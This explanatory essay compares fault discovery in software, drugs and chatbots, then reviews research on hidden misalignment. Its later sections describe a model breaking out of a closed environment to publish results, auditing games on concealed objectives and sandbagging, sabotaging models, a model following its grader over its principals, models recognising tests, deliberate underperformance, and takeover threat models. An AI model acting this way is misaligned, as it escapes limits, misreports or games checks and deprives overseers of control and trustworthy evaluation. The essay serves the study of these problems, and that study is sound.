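A fault that ordinary use can trigger may still appear extremely rarely. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises his data, grouping the faults by how often each would cause a failure for a single user. The proportions were similar across all nine products, and the averages are below.

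| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of all faults | Share of failures users experience |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a failure for a user only once in 5,000 years. The two groups of faults that caused failures most often contained 1.4% of the faults but caused more than half of the failures.

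Suppose a developer discovers faults only through use, and perfectly repairs each one the first time it causes a failure. Adams's proportions imply that after 100 years of combined use, for example by 100 customers for a year each, failures would be about 88% less frequent, but about 81% of the original faults would still be in the product. The developer might conclude from the drop in failures that hardly any faults were left to find.

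The problem was probably worse than Adams found, because he could study only faults that somebody had noticed, which leaves out the rarest. According to Cobb and Mills, he also traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else.

Rare faults appear sooner in heavily used products. If a million people use a product continuously, a fault that each of them would encounter once in 5,000 years affects someone about every two days. But each person affected sees it only once and probably cannot reproduce it, so it is easy to dismiss as a passing glitch.

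Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should imitate ordinary use, because this finds the most frequent failures first. They calculated that it improved reliability 21 times as effectively as trying to run every part of the program. They were promoting their own method of building software, but their argument is sound for accidental failures. It is weaker for security, because an attacker can look for an input that ordinary users would never send. The researchers who extracted memorised text from ChatGPT used an unusual prompt of this kind.

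### AI and the backlog of old flaws

In 2026, AI systems began finding old vulnerabilities in large numbers. Anthropic wrote that many of the flaws its model Claude Mythos Preview had found were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video. In the 2022 study, known FFmpeg flaws lasted three years on average.

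TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman shared a graph in September of a steep rise in recorded vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 kernel flaws and wrote repairs for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. For comparison, Alexopoulos and colleagues had been able to match 1,473 kernel vulnerabilities from all previous years to their repairs.

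The oldest of these flaws were in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large scientific equipment. The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that four flaws had existed for 14.5 to 31.5 years. An AI system called Cipher found them in three hours and 49 minutes.

These discoveries raise the average age of newly found flaws, even though people are finding those flaws sooner than they otherwise would have. Suppose programmers normally find 100 flaws a year with an average age of four years. If an AI system finds another 100 with an average age of 15, the year's average jumps to 9.5 years. Someone who looked only at this average would think discovery had slowed. A better measure is the share of new flaws that people find within, say, a year of their introduction, but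 that data will take time to collect.

Alexopoulos and colleagues had already seen the average age of flaws rise by about 43 days a year. They considered whether programmers were removing flaws faster than they added them, but thought it more likely that new flaws were arriving at least as fast as old ones were removed. The searches of 2026 may mean that flaws are now being removed faster than they are added, at least in the best-examined software. The searches also confirm that the earlier lists were missing many old flaws. However, reports about AI tend to mention the oldest flaws found, and 27 or 31 years is not a typical age.

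### How AI services compare

| | Drugs | Conventional software | Language-model services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Patients, usually with a prescription on record | Anyone whose computer or data depends on the code, often unknowingly | Users, and people affected by what users do with the answers |
| Who must report harm | Manufacturers; doctors mostly volunteer | Few general duties; finders mostly volunteer | Some developers, for a narrow range of serious incidents |
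| Is there a comparison group? | Yes in trials; later only through health records | Seldom needed, since a test can show the flaw directly | Developers can create one; outsiders rarely can |
| How fast the product changes | The drug itself hardly changes | New versions every few weeks to every few years | Often within weeks, sometimes unannounced |
| Can others reproduce the defect? | Not in the same patient's life | Usually, once they know what triggers it | Sometimes, but answers vary and old versions disappear |

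AI developers have some advantages over drug companies in finding defects. They can keep a complete record of what the product did, so when they learn of a new kind of failure they can search for earlier examples, as Anthropic did with its test transcripts. A drug company has no such record of what a pill did inside each patient. AI developers can also randomly assign users to different versions of a model, which gives them a comparison group of millions at little cost. But the comparison helps only if they measure the right outcome. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o measured whether people liked the answers and came back, which is much like judging Vioxx by how well it relieved pain without checking for heart problems.

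Developers can also withdraw a faulty model quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas even drugs launched after 1960 took a median of three years to be withdrawn after the first report. Conventional software is often slow to repair too, because customers have to install the new version themselves. Krell says laboratories using EPICS freeze their software for years at a time because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments.

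In other ways AI is harder to monitor. Researchers can estimate from prescription records how many people took a drug, but outsiders seldom know how many people used a particular version of a chatbot, or for what. Without that number they can't tell whether 50 reported breakdowns are many or few. OpenAI's estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning were a rare exception.

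Frequent updates make quick repairs possible, but they also obscure slow harms. Vioxx was the same drug in 2004 as in 1999, whereas OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year, or one about every ten weeks. At that pace, someone harmed after 18 months of use would have talked to seven or eight versions, and researchers could hardly tell which was responsible. A company might also replace a harmful version before anyone noticed the harm, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left the Claude app before the public learned how much of a Harry Potter book it could reproduce.

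Tay's and Grok's failures were discovered in hours, and they are famous partly because they were so easy to see. Comparing them with the 4.2 years for drugs therefore does not show that AI's faults come to light thousands of times faster. A drug that made most patients violently ill on the first day would fail its trials and never reach the market, so it would not appear in Downing's figures. Companies release chatbots after much less testing of their effects on people, so some of their obvious faults appear in public.

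A fairer comparison is between harms that take time to develop. The public learned of GPT-4o's answers to Adam Raine 15 months after the model's launch, and of Character.AI's answers to Sewell Setzer 25 months after its launch. These delays are closer to those for drugs, though still shorter. They come only from cases that have surfaced so far. More than half of the affected drugs in Downing's study took over four years to receive their first new warning, and ChatGPT turned four only on 30 November 2026.

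## Experiments on hidden misalignment, and what visible failures can tell us about it

Hidden misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions in ways that its ordinary outputs do not show. For example, a model might work carefully when it expects someone to check the result and carelessly when it does not. Nearly all the failures compared so far left something a person could see, such as a tweet, a stored log or a teenager's chat history. Some people nevertheless argue from these cases that hidden faults will also be found in time for developers to correct them.

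### The argument from fast correction

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the argument at length. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could then only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

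1. Each model is only a little more capable than the one before, so its new faults are only a little more dangerous.
2. Millions of people use it in ways no tester would think of, so the faults appear soon.
3. The developer can withdraw or retrain the model cheaply while the harm is still small.
4. Each fault becomes a test for the next model, so safety improves along with ability.

The record supports the second and third steps for conspicuous failures such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI reversed within days. There is also evidence that testers fail to anticipate what users will do. OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 and wrote of the first two years that release had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI had feared most.

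OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies the argument to misalignment. The company had given some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one task, the model was supposed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model was working in a closed environment that kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the environment and then submitted its work publicly.

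OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

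This is a good example of correcting a problem with little harm, but the replay mainly measured how much the safeguards caught. OpenAI says the model also behaved better, but gives no figures for how often it still tried to get around its restrictions. If the model keeps trying and a monitor stops it, safety depends on the monitor keeping up as models become more capable. The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

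### The reply: some failures allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known reply in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the history of AI into the time before some system could overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that people can survive and learn from mistakes made before that point, but that a serious mistake after it is final. Developers therefore have to do all their testing on systems that could not take over, and their methods then have to work on the first attempt with a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

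This reply is consistent with every short delay in the record, because even a thousand quick repairs to weak models would be evidence only that developers can repair weak models. Having many users also wouldn't help much in discovering the failure if the dangerous behaviour needs an opportunity that no user ever provides, since its frequency in the discovery-rate formula would then be almost zero.

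The two sides disagree mostly about the first and fourth steps. Iteration could work, even though the last failure would be irreversible, if severe failures are always preceded by milder, related ones and fixing those also removes the cause of the severe ones. But if a fix removes only the visible symptom, each round of fixes makes the model look safer than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will carry over reliably to much stronger ones.

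OpenAI accepts part of this, saying it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default" and that findings from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, long before users could find any faults. In November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would need neither precaution if it trusted release to reveal every fault in time.

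### Auditing games

Researchers can use an auditing game to learn how hard hidden faults are to find. One team trains a model to have a certain trait, and others examine the model to try to discover the trait without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model was trained on invented documents describing these flaws and learned to exploit them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model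 text and read its answers.

A user might well have noticed the chocolate, but it was harder to discover that a single motive explained dozens of seemingly unrelated oddities. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same problem to AI investigators, which solved it in 13% of attempts when they worked alone and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many investigators. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving it. The researchers had also used this problem to develop the investigators, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

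Investigators can't always find the source of a trait in the training data, since it may be very rare there or absent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested investigators who had no access to the data that had planted the motive. The study's new tool turns the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into readable sentences. Investigators found the motive between 12% and 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals.

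Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using one with publicly downloadable weights. Automated questioning easily revealed its objective at first, but almost never did after the researchers trained the model to hide it. They also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the flaws. They did not run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether the pattern would have led an investigator to the objective.

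Finding a trait is harder still when investigators also have to clear innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute studied models that hide their abilities in tests. One team made five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and the other three had harmless habits that looked suspicious. Three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to examine the models' answers and internals. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and accusing all three innocent models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly. Both results were below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

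The same study found that training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. This training sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so it was a poor way to tell the two groups apart. A developer might therefore be able to remove this fault without finding out which models had it.

Models that don't try to hide are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher using transcripts from an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands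 of transcripts obscured it.

These saboteur models generally behaved better when the work was unrelated to Anthropic. On one set of coding tasks from ordinary customers, two of the three models committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time. A public release would have given millions of people access to the models, but few of those people would have encountered the sabotage.

A larger comparison shows how much the result depends on the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers, and trained them all not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only hold conversations, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.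 In the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

Investigators with complete records may still fail to recognise sabotage in them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested people with AI assistance on transcripts containing 33 acts of sabotage. With half credit for partial answers, the people identified 21.9% of the acts, while the best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, identified 37.1%. The people were also only slightly better than chance at judging which transcripts contained sabotage. Given one sabotaged and one clean transcript, they would be more suspicious of the sabotaged one about 59% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-6 Astra.

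### What users cannot do

Ordinary users cannot do most of what helped in these games, such as inspecting a commercial model's weights, searching its training data or training copies of it. The most successful tools in AuditBench did not require the weights, but they required control over how text reaches the model, which a normal chat window does not offer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can do all of this except search the training data, so the public might find a hidden trait more easily in an open model.

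Users can still discover some hidden traits through conversation alone, which in AuditBench was reliable for traits such as flattery that appear in ordinary answers. Users also have months or years with a publicly released model, while the investigators in these games had hours or days. But the investigators knew there might be something to find, whereas most users don't suspect it.

We cannot convert success in a game into a number of days until discovery, partly because planted traits may differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training can leave unusually readable traces, which would make the planted traits too easy to find. Taylor and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. They trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to write out reasoning about it that an investigator could have read.

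### Reward-seeking in an OpenAI training run

These traits were all artificial. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for one that ordinary training might produce by itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the results. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them work.

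The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two possibilities by changing what a model believed. They made two copies and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies took the same test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could complete a coding task by breaking the promise. A model that cares only about what its developers want should break the promise less often when it believes they value honesty.

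They applied this to early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed the grader, whichever side the grader took. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports, and in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model became more inclined to follow the grader as training went on, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

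Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, except with a model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The o3 versions also came from a training run aimed at ability, without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. They are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency that a model's normal work does not reveal.

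Measuring hidden misalignment took far more access than a user has. For the coding-style tests alone, the researchers trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. They also tested two open-weight models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tasks. That training raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

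### When a model recognises a test

A developer who cannot see a tendency in ordinary use may try to provoke it in a test, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. In its 2026 study, Anthropic used its activation-reading tool to look for signs that Claude suspected a test. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic found these signs in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations with users. The tool's output sometimes includes false details, so these rates are approximate, but the gap between tests and real use is large.

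A model may suspect a test and still act as it would without one. Højmark and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They quote models that noticed they were facing a choice between a grader and a user, took it for a test, and sided with the user because they expected that to score well. Such a model would appear loyal to users for the wrong reason. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how common this behavior is. In its study of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

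Developers face another problem when a model mistakes a real situation for a test. Anthropic rebuilt part of the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems. In the reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would act in a real one. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a test seems to have mattered less than it appeared to, since making the situation look more real hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

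Conversations after release are better evidence than tests of how models normally behave, because models rarely seem to suspect a test in ordinary use. But ordinary use seldom offers the opportunities that worry critics most, such as a chance to disable the software that monitors the model, so developers have to rely on tests for those situations.

### What Bayes' rule allows

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Suppose a model has some form of hidden misalignment, and consider two possibilities. Either people would find it within a year of launch ("fast") or they would not ("slow"). Someone gives "fast" a 30% chance, then learns that the public has discovered many conspicuous failures within days. The chance should become

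P(fast | record) = P(fast) × P(record | fast) ÷ [P(fast) × P(record | fast) + P(slow) × P(record | slow)]

Anyone can see that a chatbot is praising Hitler, whether or not anybody can detect a hidden motive. If a record of such failures is 80% likely under either possibility, it leaves the 30% chance unchanged: 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 0.30. A hundred more such failures wouldn't change it either.

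In practice the two likelihoods are probably not quite equal, because the same channels can reveal both kinds of fault, and a company that catches obvious failures quickly may have better channels in general. Curious users probe models for many reasons, stored logs can contain evidence of either kind of fault, and AI reviewers can read far more than people can. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses.

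As a second example, suppose these channels are equally likely to be good or poor. People have a 40% chance of finding hidden misalignment within a year if the channels are good and a 20% chance if they are poor, which again averages 30%. Their chance of finding a conspicuous failure quickly is 90% with good channels and 60% with poor ones.

1. After one fast discovery, the chance that the channels are good is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.
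2. The chance of finding hidden misalignment within a year is then 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 32%.

The record now raises the estimate, but by only two points. After ten independent fast discoveries, the channels are about 98% likely to be good, and the estimate is just under 40%. It can't exceed 40%, because even good channels find hidden misalignment only 40% of the time. Treating each of the ten as separate evidence about hidden misalignment, as strong as the first, would wrongly give 52%.

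A developer could test detection directly by planting a harmless hidden trait in a model without telling the people who watch for faults. If those people had a 60% chance of finding it in the "fast" case and a 10% chance in the "slow" case, one result would shift the estimate more than any number of conspicuous failures.

| Evidence | Likelihood if "fast" | Likelihood if "slow" | Chance of "fast" afterwards |
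|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous failures found quickly, nothing shared | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| One conspicuous failure found quickly, shared channels | 80% | 73% | 32% |
| Planted trait found | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Planted trait not found | 40% | 90% | 16% |

All these probabilities are invented, and a reader can substitute others. The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Truncation pushes that ratio closer to one for the conspicuous failures, because any list of known failures omits those not yet found, which makes discovery look fairly fast.

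### The milder relatives that people have found

People have already found several milder problems related to hidden misalignment, and these are better evidence for fast correction than Grok or Tay. They include ChatGPT's made-up web searches and progress reports, as well as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which detected more cheating than in any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. They also cite a version of Claude that gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

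Before the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. One model had called price-fixing unethical in a business simulation, then reasoned its way into doing it. Another had searched for users' passwords and keys. The first step of the argument for iteration therefore holds up fairly well here. The fourth holds up less well, because despite these warnings Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

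These finds are also an incomplete sample, limited to tendencies that appeared in models' written reasoning, left traces in a log, or were already suspected by researchers. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that it was thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning had mentioned. Thinking about a grader is not misbehaviour, but the result shows that people who read only what a model writes can miss part of what affects its actions.

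### Observations that would favour each side

The most informative test of the argument from fast correction would use models with planted traits that they had learned to conceal. The argument would gain a lot of support if users and outside reviewers, with no access to weights or training data, regularly found these traits within weeks. It would also gain support if stronger AI reviewers searched the old transcripts of retired models and found nothing much worse than people already knew about. A third kind of support would be if, after a developer corrected a mild fault, a more severe one became rarer in situations the repair had not targeted. The repair would then probably have reached a cause common to both.

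The critics' case would be stronger if a new tool exposed a serious tendency in a model that millions of users had missed for years. It would also be stronger if a severe failure appeared without a milder one before it, or if fixes improved behaviour only in recognisable tests. A growing gap between how models act in tests and how they act when nothing indicates that they are being checked would be another warning sign.

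Experiments on weaker systems cannot test Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, which is about systems too powerful for people to correct. Successes with present models can make it less likely that dangerous tendencies will appear without warning, but they cannot show that the same methods will work when a failure would be irreversible. If the claim is true, the clearest confirmation would come too late to be useful, so developers would have to act on weaker evidence.
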